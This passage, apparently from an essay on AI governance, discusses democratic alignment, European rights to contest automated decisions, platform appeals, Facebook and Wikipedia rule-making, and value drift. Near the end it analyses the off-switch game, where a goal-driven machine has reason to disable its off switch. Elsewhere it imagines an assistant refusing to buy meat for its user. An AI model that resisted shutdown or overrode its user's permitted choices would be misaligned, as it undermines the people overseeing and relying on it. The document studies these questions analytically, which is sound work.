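Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the paid raters in RLHF already apply standards instead of reporting what they want for themselves. The training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, supports this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe how OpenAI asked its raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. A rater who hates poetry can still recognise that a poem is what the user asked for. If so, much of what engineers call preference data records how people apply a company's instructions, and whoever writes the instructions has more influence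 than the raters. The argument does not extend to ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up, because they have no instructions to apply.

Neither company's project let participants negotiate much. Polis participants could not offer to accept a rule they disliked in return for one they wanted, or explain to an opponent why a rule mattered to them. Huang and colleagues suggest that future projects let participants deliberate and judge particular cases, as well as vote on general statements.

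*Full-Stack Alignment*, to which Zhi-Xuan contributed, also criticises constitutions and the Model Spec as ways to represent values, because plain text leaves a language model to work out what a value is and how it applies. The paper gives the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, and warns that developers end up constantly patching vague principles that fail in new situations. It recommends structured descriptions of values that include the reasons behind them, although it admits this approach is still mostly theoretical.

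OpenAI partly addresses this problem by adding examples. The Model Spec pairs acceptable answers with unacceptable ones, usually for borderline requests. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides it, and the unacceptable one begins by raising ethical questions. A reader learns far more from this example than from "be non-judgmental", and has something specific to object to if she thinks a chatbot should not help sell cigarettes.

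### Whether a survey makes the rules legitimate

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people affected, rather than experts in ethics, should decide an AI's rules. If anyone could prove which rules were correct, a company could justify imposing them. Since nobody can, those who favour public decisions hope that a fair procedure will justify the rules instead.

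Schuster and Kilov argue that current proposals for democratic alignment, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, all rely on procedures that are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that RLHF and Constitutional AI are techniques for getting rules into a model, whoever chose the rules. Anthropic's experiment supports this reply, because the company used the same technique with the public's constitution and its own. But the reply does not show that a survey is a democratic way to choose the rules.

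One possible justification for letting the public decide the rules is that it leads to better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, but a defender of this view has to show that people would be better off under rules chosen by the public than under rules written by competent experts. Anthropic's two models come close to such a comparison, although the employees who wrote the rules for one of them were not a panel of ethicists. The models performed about equally well apart from the difference in bias, and no test measured whether users were better off.

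Large groups might also be more likely to find the correct rule. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. However, voters who get their views from the same news stories are not independent, and the theorem could equally support a vote among experts. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it is hard to combine with a case for democracy based on doubt that one exists.

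The other justification for public decisions is that they prevent some people from imposing their values on others. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Whether this coerces its user depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, she is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the refusal restricts her freedom. A defender of public decisions would then have to show that this coercion is unjustified, that a public procedure would justify it, and that experts could not deal with the problem another way.

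Experts could also make sure that people can choose between assistants with different rules, or use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose the experts give a 20% chance to the view that buying meat is a serious wrong, worth −10, and an 80% chance to the view that it is harmless and that refusing is a minor interference, worth −1. Buying the meat then scores 0.2 × −10 = −2 and refusing scores 0.8 × −1 = −0.8, so under this rule the assistant should refuse. A user who thinks buying meat is harmless may not find this much less of an imposition, even though the experts think she is probably right.

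Public procedures have weaknesses too. Someone has to choose the procedure before anyone can vote, and in Anthropic's case staff chose the population, the platform and the way of scoring agreement. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to govern an AI. The public constitution left out the conflict between liberty and the common good for this reason, so a company using it would have to use its own judgement on that conflict.

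A group of 1,002 people may be large enough to speak for everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum count random selection among the procedures that can be democratic, and juries are much smaller. But jurors hear evidence and argue with each other before deciding, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants did not. A jury's acquittal also stands even if the judge disagrees, whereas both companies were free to ignore anything their participants wanted.

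## The right to contest a decision: European law and platform appeals

European law gives people more power than the participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects had, though over individual decisions rather than rules. Companies still write most of the rules, but someone whose post or account was removed, or who was refused a loan, can often make the company reconsider.

### What the law grants

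Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted fully automated decisions that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way, such as refusing her a loan. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles her at least to have a person step in, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

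A company could try to avoid this by splitting the decision in two. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the lender could not have explained the score to the applicant, and SCHUFA would officially have made no decision.

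It is hard to contest a score without knowing what produced it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a formula alone was not enough. One useful kind of explanation describes how different data would have changed the result. For example, if the credit agency had said that the customer would have passed the check with one fewer change of address, the customer could have replied that one of the recorded addresses was wrong. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

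In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal would not change the three safeguards in Article 22(3).

Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation, but no right to have the decision changed. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, even if a person takes the final decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay may affect it too.

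The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review of such a decision and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company has to correct it or pay compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

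Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to all but the smallest online platforms. If a platform removes a user's post, makes it less visible or suspends their account, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform may not use software alone to decide complaints.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Prompt Media's *Cum te poți apăra, fără să mergi în instanță, dacă o platformă* (2026), a guide for Romanian readers, explains that these bodies normally have 90 days to answer, or 180 in complicated cases, and that their decisions bind neither side. No body had applied for certification in Romania, so Romanians had to use one certified in another member state.

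### One photograph

Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in Czechia, although both nipples were blurred in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. The DSA allowed the photographer to complain to Facebook under Article 20 or go straight to an outside body. In December 2025 the photographer submitted a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), staff check that the dispute is of a kind they handle, then ask the platform for the post. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the removal was consistent with the platform's rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, they may decide for the user by default, without seeing it.

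The reviewers saw this photograph and disagreed with Meta. They recommended putting it back but showing it only to adults, as Meta's policy on nudity requires. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average.

Meta could have refused. That same month, the Centre received a dispute about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missiles. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April.

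The photographer won by showing that Facebook had misapplied Meta's rules, and most disputes are of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and the rest to remove content reported as illegal. If Meta's rules had banned all nudity, the Centre would have had much less reason to disagree.

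### How many decisions people overturn

The latest figures come from the Commission and from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
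| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | 74% |

The 74% covers only a minority of the people who sought the Centre's help. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Centre received 43,000 disputes. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that it initially accepted about 19,600 of them. It issued about 16,800 decisions, of which about 10,000 were default decisions for the user and 1,950 were decided for the platform because the dispute fell outside the DSA. Reviewers therefore examined the content and sided with the user in roughly 3,700 cases, or 22% of all decisions.

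A default decision does not show that the platform was wrong, and it may not help the user much. Most default decisions concern suspended accounts. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but received the content it needed for fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in about 35% of those cases. Google sent two of the more than 850 pieces of content that the Centre requested in the year to September.

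### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose which decisions to contest, so we can't conclude that platforms get 30% or 74% of their decisions wrong. The table shows two invented platforms that each remove a million posts. Users of the first are quite likely to appeal when it makes a mistake, while users of the second usually don't. In this example, reviewers always reach the right answer.

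| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 2,000 (10%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,900 (0.5%) | 4,500 (0.5%) |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 29% | 31% |
| Wrongful removals that nobody corrects | 18,000 | 98,000 |

The second platform makes five times as many mistakes, yet the reversal rates are almost the same. Estimating an error rate would require reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones.

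Some of those who contest decisions are expert at choosing cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed in the year to March. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% of those from Never Again, a Polish association. The gap may reflect how the groups chose their cases or how well platforms moderate each language.

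The rise from 59% to 74% is just as hard to interpret. Scam cases explain only a little of it. The Centre disagreed with platforms in 86% of about 1,000 cases where they had left up suspected scams, but without those cases the overall figure would still be about 71%. Platforms may have become worse at applying their rules, or users may have become better at choosing what to dispute.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fairer

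Appeals might be worth having even if few people won, if they made decisions more acceptable. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested this in a large online experiment on automated moderation, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, people also objected to things that a reviewer of a single case could not fix, such as the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

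One explanation is that people care more about the result than about the process. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users randomly chosen posts with randomly assigned decisions, each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier research had suggested that juries would seem the most legitimate because they are independent and represent the public. But whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it.

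That is awkward for anyone who hopes a good procedure will reconcile people to decisions they dislike. It may also help explain the earlier experiment's result, since being able to appeal does not alone change a decision. However, Pan and colleagues' participants were judging other people's posts, and the photographer might have felt differently about an outside review than a bystander would. Neither experiment measures whether appeals correct mistakes, and the photograph was restored regardless of how fair the process felt.

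Appeals can also be used to judge whether someone who broke the rules is ready to come back. Discord hosts online communities, called servers, whose own moderators can ban people. Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, interviewed 17 of these moderators, nine in focus groups and eight individually. Platforms mostly use appeals to find errors, but these moderators used them to assess readiness to return, so a banned member can succeed by accepting that the ban was right. The moderators described the process as fair and good for their communities, but said it put extra strain on them. The researchers did not interview people who had appealed, so the study is better evidence of what moderators intend than of how appellants experience the process.

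### What a complaint adds to behaviour

A system that learns only from behaviour has particular trouble detecting its own wrongful refusals, because a refusal prevents the behaviour that might have shown it was a mistake. A lender that turns someone down never finds out whether she would have repaid, and once Facebook removes a photograph, nobody can like it, share it or scroll past it. The person's complaint may then be the only evidence that the decision was wrong.

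A complaint can also give reasons. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Francie Latour, who was shopping for groceries when a man directed a racist insult at her two young sons. She repeated his words on Facebook to tell her friends what had happened, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, when only two friends had responded. A model trained on posts containing that insult would have learned mostly from abusive ones, and two reactions could hardly have corrected it. Latour could have explained in one sentence that she was quoting an attack on her children.

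Her explanation would also have shown a kind of case that the rule's writers might have overlooked, in which a victim repeats an insult. A reviewer who had never thought about such posts could immediately tell quotation from abuse. A model that learned from reactions would need enough surviving examples to learn the distinction, though, and its own deletions would keep those examples scarce.

A defender of learning from behaviour could answer that platforms should train their software on successful appeals. This would probably help, but the software would learn most about the mistakes that people contest, and the invented platforms above show that these may be a small share of all mistakes.

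### Who pays and who has time

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified dispute bodies, all free to users. The platforms pay for each review, even when they win. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages a large number of disputes and reduces quality.

They compare the system with the laboratory experiment that inspired it. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation, and found that outside review made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the experiment, the reviewer's decision bound the platform, and the person complaining paid a substantial fee, refundable only if she won. Under the DSA, decisions are not binding, and bodies may charge users only a nominal fee. Users can choose between bodies, so any that charges is at a disadvantage.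 Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when a change in the regulations made its service free.

A refundable fee does discourage weak complaints. Suppose getting a post back is worth V euros to a user, her chance of winning is p and the fee is €10. It is worth complaining if

p × V > (1 − p) × 10

If the post is worth €10 to her, she needs a better than even chance of winning to justify the appeal. If it is worth €2, she needs a chance above 83%. But the fee also deters people who underestimate their chances or cannot spare €10, even if their complaints are good.

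Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry partnership whose working group consists of platforms, and platforms would save money if fewer people complained. The Centre's figures only partly support their argument. The Centre turned away more than half of the disputes it received, which suggests many were misdirected or incomplete. But when reviewers saw the content, they agreed with the user three times out of four, so the disputes that reach that stage are generally not frivolous.

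Even a free complaint takes time and some skill. The Centre's form is available in seven languages but not Czech, so the photographer had to complete it in a foreign language. Users also need to know that outside bodies exist, and the Centre complains that platforms still do too little to tell them.

Moderators can shift work onto users who appeal. Lee, Doan and colleagues describe AppealMod, a tool for Reddit that makes banned users provide detailed information before a moderator considers their appeal. This saves moderators time and exposes them to less abuse. It may also filter out people who have a good case but write poorly.

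Organisations can contest some decisions on people's behalf. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The players could hardly have contested each comment themselves. The Centre disagreed with Meta in all of the first 20 cases it reviewed, but several of the comments stayed up. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three monitoring groups' cases, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

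The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, by outside researchers, examines five problem areas, including the enforcement of decisions. It concludes that the system works but that its effectiveness depends partly on platforms cooperating in good faith. As long as platforms can ignore the decisions, a user may spend two months winning a dispute and still not get her post back.

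### Winning back one name at a time

Facebook once required people to use the name on their driving licence, credit card or student card. Its software systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues recount that Lance Brown Eyes got his account and name back and that many others appealed against their suspensions, but the software stayed the same.

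Suppose such software wrongly suspends 100 people a month, half of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds. After a year, 600 people have their accounts back, but the other 600 do not, and the software will wrongly suspend another 100 people the next month. Facebook could have learned from the successful appeals that its software was misjudging a whole group of names, but a right of review does not require a company to look for such patterns.

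Brown Eyes told the *Washington Post* that Facebook had let him change his name back, and asked about everyone else it had discriminated against. He urged other Native Americans to fight back. They eventually persuaded Facebook to change how it made these decisions. They did this through the press because the appeals process gave them no way to propose a different rule.

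## The right to change the rule: Facebook, Wikipedia and the Oversight Board

Facebook's real-name rule was part of its Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, the company's contract with users. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users vote on changes to that contract. But only the company could put a change on the ballot, so users could not call a vote to relax the real-name rule.

### Facebook's three votes

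In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms of use without warning, and users protested that the company was claiming rights over what they had posted. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, responded by offering them a part in writing the rules. Facebook (2009) announced that the company would publish a proposed change, collect comments, then publish a revised version with a summary of the most common comments. If enough people commented, a threshold later set at more than 7,000, all active users could vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted. The process did not cover decisions about launching products.

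Facebook held three votes. The 2009 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) and ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). The 2012 figures come from the company's own statements, Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Against the change | Outcome |
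|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 26% | Adopted |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% | Adopted |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% | Adopted |

Facebook went ahead with its own proposal after every user vote. Turnout never came close to the level that would have made a vote binding, and the last vote would have needed about 450 times as many voters. One of the changes Facebook made in December 2012 was to end the votes.

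In many referendums, a proposal fails if too few people vote. At Facebook, low turnout left the decision to the company, which had proposed the change, so supporters could help the change by not voting. Suppose 16% of users oppose a change and 15% support it. If they all vote, turnout is 31%, the result binds Facebook and the change fails. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 16% and Facebook can make the change.

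As Facebook grew, votes became easier to trigger but harder to make binding, according to eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies*. To trigger a vote, one user in about 29,000 had to comment in 2009, but only one in about 140,000 by late 2012. The turnout needed for a binding vote rose from 60 million people to 300 million. After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider a lower threshold, according to Ortutay (2009) in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*. Three years later, Schrage (2012) acknowledged in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process had not changed. Even a 1% threshold would have required 10 million votes that December.

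Before the first vote, five computer scientists at Cambridge called the scheme "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They objected that Facebook would choose the options, decide who counted as an active user, and be free to repeat a proposal until people tired of voting. It could also make changes for "administrative reasons", which it had not defined, without consulting anyone. They wrongly expected the privacy policy to stay off the ballot, since Facebook included that policy's successor in 2012. But they were right that Facebook would set the agenda. Its users could at most have vetoed a change, so they had no right of revision.

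Facebook also did not have to give reasons for overruling its voters. After 87% of them rejected the June 2012 changes, the company explained its decision only by citing the low turnout and saying it had "considered a number of factors".

### Whether the voters spoke for everyone else

Turnout was low in 2009 partly because the old and new documents were long and very similar. The Los Angeles Times estimated that it took an hour to work out what the vote was about. Julius Harper, who had helped to lead the protests, blamed poor publicity. In December 2012, Facebook advertised the vote by email and in people's news feeds. Turnout nearly doubled from June, but only about seven users in 10,000 voted. Many people may have sensibly decided that the vote wasn't worth an hour, given how unlikely it was to bind the company.

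Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* quotes a user who argued that the turnout was more than sufficient. He said about 3,000 responses would be enough to estimate a whole population's opinion to within 3.5 percentage points, and Facebook had more than 650,000. A random sample would need only about 800 for that precision. But these voters chose to take part, and a large number of volunteers can be less representative than a small random sample. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 7.4 to 1 among those who voted. If opponents were ten times as likely as supporters to vote, only about 42% of all users opposed the change.

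Facebook could have paid 1,000 randomly chosen users to compare the documents. That would have measured opinion to within about three percentage points and included people who would never have volunteered. Facebook could then have agreed to follow the majority of that group, without needing 300 million people to vote.

Facebook said it was ending the votes because the system that triggered them rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). Ortutay (2012), in *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*, reports that many users left objections of one or two words. A determined minority could also dominate the process. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, reports in *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) that a single campaign group generated 30,000 comments on the German version of the proposals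 that spring.

These problems were real, but they didn't justify abolishing the vote. The campaign could force a ballot but not decide its result, and people had little reason to write long comments when Facebook was counting them towards the number needed to trigger a vote. Facebook could have raised that number as it grew. Instead, it ended the vote, kept a seven-day comment period, and added webcasts and a way to ask its chief privacy officer questions. Comments still had some influence, and those of November 2012 led Facebook to clarify how it would share data with its affiliates.

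Schrage also argued that regulators now held the company to account. One was the US Federal Trade Commission, whose settlement with Facebook required regular privacy audits. Regulators can enforce the law, but they can't help a user who wants Facebook to replace one lawful rule with another.

### How Wikipedia makes rules for machines

On Wikipedia, any editor can propose a rule, usually by opening a public discussion called a request for comment. Someone who took no part in the discussion then closes it. The closer is supposed to weigh the arguments in light of existing policy, as well as note how many people support each side. There is no minimum turnout.

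Editors also control which programs, called bots, may edit. Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to be useful, harmless and approved, and to have its own account. A standing committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, discusses each request for approval. One bot, ClueBot NG, uses a neural network that has learned from examples to detect vandalism, which the bot then undoes. People decide whether the bot may act on the network's predictions.

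Editors took longer to deal with text from language models. In 2023, they considered a ban too harsh because the tools saved people time. By August 2025, one reviewer was complaining of an endless flood of terrible drafts, and editors had agreed on a way to delete suspected AI articles quickly. That October, a request for comment produced Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. Willison (2025) records that from 24 November, when it took effect, editors were not supposed to use the models to generate new articles from scratch.

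That left a large gap, because an editor could still paste generated paragraphs into an existing article. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a stronger version, by 40 to 2 according to Quartz. The new version, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Under the guideline, reviewers should not act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. They should look at the person's editing record and check whether the text meets Wikipedia's other rules.

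Editors had a full right of revision. They proposed a rule, got a decision on it, found the rule too weak and replaced it within four months.

Wikipedia's editors write the rules for articles, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, controls much of the software, just as Facebook kept its product decisions outside its votes. In June 2025, the Foundation began testing AI-written summaries of articles. Editors called the idea "ghastly", and the Foundation halted the rollout that month, though no vote or request for comment had compelled it to.

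### Forty-two people and three years

Only 42 editors decided Wikipedia's rule, which affects everyone who reads the English site, while 668,872 users voted at Facebook. That makes capture by a committed few a greater concern at Wikipedia. In the editors' defence, they had to argue in public, and anyone who disagrees can reopen the question. They also check and delete bad text, so they know more about it than most readers. Both points have some force, but reopening a question takes time and a familiarity with Wikipedia's procedures that most readers lack.

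A wider vote can produce a different kind of rule. On the German Wikipedia, a ballot that ended in February 2026 passed a ban on AI-generated content by 208 votes to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders risk a permanent block. About a third of voters opposed it. On the English Wikipedia, the editor closing the discussion might have decided that such a split was not a consensus and left the old rule in place.

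The person who words the question also influences the result. In 2022, English Wikipedia held a request for comment on creating articles in large numbers. RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor (2022), who closed the discussion, explain in *Closing statement for Article Creation at Scale RFC* that one question asked people to rank seven options without making clear how the rankings would be scored. They had to improvise a points system after everyone had answered. Different scoring methods can produce different winners from the same rankings, so it would have been fairer to settle the method first.

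Wikipedia's procedure is slow. The ban on generated text came more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and by then reports of problems were overwhelming editors. But the existing rules on accuracy and sourcing applied in the meantime, and the delay gave editors much more experience to draw on than they would have had in 2023. A fast procedure can exclude people who need time to read. Bonneau and colleagues thought users needed at least a month to review a complicated document, but Facebook allowed itself notice periods as short as three days. It also published the proposed Statement in only five languages, although the site was available in 53.

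### The Oversight Board and the duty to answer

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, reviews decisions about individual posts and can recommend changes to Meta's rules or software. Users who have lost an appeal to Facebook or Instagram can petition the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board chooses a very small share of the petitions. Meta must carry out the Board's decision about a post unless doing so would break the law. It can refuse the recommended changes, but it has to respond to them publicly.

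One of the Board's first cases shows how this can work. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it contained photographs of nipples, although the rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of breast cancer. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board heard the case anyway. It recommended that Meta make its software better at reading text in images, since the text in the woman's images would have shown what the post was about. Meta later did so.

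However, the woman had no right to a recommendation. She could ask for her post back, but the Board decided whether to hear her case and whether it raised a wider problem. Meta can also change its rules without the Board. In January 2025, it loosened its hateful conduct policy, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the change hastily and outside its regular procedure.

Suppose the user in the calendar example wants a rule that the assistant must ask her before offering any hour after six. Under Facebook's process, she would have to wait for her employer to propose the rule. Under Wikipedia's, she could propose it herself and try to persuade the colleagues who joined the discussion. Under the Oversight Board's, she would contest one evening booking and hope that the reviewers picked her case and recommended the rule. Her employer could then refuse, but it would have to explain why.

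That explanation would give her something to argue with, though it would not change the rule. If the company replied that constant questions would annoy the staff, she could ask the staff whether they agreed. If it said only that it had "considered a number of factors", its critics would have nothing to test. But a duty to answer is weak protection against a company that doesn't mind giving unpopular reasons.

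### Why rules go out of date

Even a rule that everyone supports may need revising when circumstances change. Some of Wikipedia's earliest bots turned census data into short articles about American towns. The editors who first wrote rules for bots could not have planned for chatbots.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when AI assistants fail to keep up with such changes. The three Google DeepMind researchers extend Kanwal and Tran's concern with changing preferences from single users to whole populations. In their model, V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of her friends, each step works as follows:

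M(t+1) = M(t) + λ × [V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × [M(t) − V(t)] + w × [E(t) − V(t)]

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. The assistant also influences her, pulling her back towards its estimate with strength α. If conditions shift by a steady amount v at each step, these equations imply that her values end up trailing them by

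(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence on her. If α is 0.2 and the assistant updates slowly, with λ = 0.05, the gap grows to 0.5. If the assistant updates faster, with λ = 0.5 and the same α, the gap is 0.14.

She might not notice the problem. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them. The probability that they rely on it is exp(−γ × d²), where d is the distance between M and V. The slow assistant is 0.2 behind her, so if γ is 1, she relies on it 96% of the time, even though it is 0.7 behind current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

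The model contains no data about real people, and it assumes that some set of values fits the times best. Tomašev and colleagues say that they intend no ethical claim, and that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity. Within those limits, the model is useful for comparing the two approaches. A written rule that nobody revises resembles an assistant with λ = 0, which falls further behind at every step. Learning from behaviour seems better by this comparison, although a fast learner follows only what the person now values, and its own influence may have kept her values out of date. A right of revision lets someone who notices that conditions have changed say so immediately, before her habits change. Whether the rule then changes soon enough depends on the procedure, and Wikipedia's took years.

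### Proposals for AI systems

Some researchers want to develop AI systems within groups that already argue about their own rules. In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) criticise surveys that collect preferences only once, away from the situations where people will use a system. Judging a system's output can change what people want from it, as some participants in Pittsburgh found.

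Zent and colleagues define an online community as having a shared identity and its own norms, so ChatGPT's users as a whole don't qualify. They would start from what a community has already written, such as its rules, so that researchers don't have to ask members everything from scratch. They would also use members' discussions of real cases as feedback on a model, and watch how shared ideas spread and change. Wikipedia already does some of this, since its editors help select data, build the models that grade edits, and check the results.

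The approach would suit a system that serves one community, but existing rules may mostly reflect the views of the members who had time to write them. Researchers can also exploit such groups. Zent and colleagues cite an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where researchers secretly posted AI-written comments to see whether they changed people's minds. Zent and colleagues want communities to be partners instead of subjects, but that alone would not give members the right to change the rules.

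*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes letting communities write "value profiles", sets of standards that software can read. Each user would choose which profiles apply in which situations. For instance, someone could choose a profile with the rule that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. If signing up took three steps, an AI that designed web pages for her could not require five to cancel, however much money that would earn the company. The profile would be binding input, like the words a user mutes on X.

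Members who disliked their community's profile could copy it, change it and start a new community without reaching a turnout threshold or persuading the majority. Mayer admits that this could divide people into hardened groups, that large communities could overpower small ones, and that managing many profiles would be tiring. The framework is a research plan, and no trial has yet tested whether people would use it.

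Leaving a community also doesn't help when one rule has to cover everyone. If two people in a group chat choose conflicting profiles, the platform resolves the conflict using a method it set in advance. Fixed "meta-rules", based on human rights and existing law, would apply to all profiles, and no community could override them. Mayer wants these set through a broad democratic process, like the one that produced Anthropic's public constitution, although the people who wrote that document had no right to revise it.

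## When a person objects: evidence or instruction

A right to contest a decision protects nobody if the machine can overrule the person exercising that right. In Russell's assistance game, whether the machine defers depends on what it infers about the person's preferences from the objection. Under an explicit procedure, the objection has the effect the procedure specifies, even if the machine calculates that the person is wrong.

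### Why an unsure machine lets people stop it

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would leave the switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

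If she always judges correctly, the robot loses nothing by waiting, because she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting helps only because her decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and gain nothing by waiting.

The table shows the robot's expected reward in an invented example, where a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 1. The fallible person objects to 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones.

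| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

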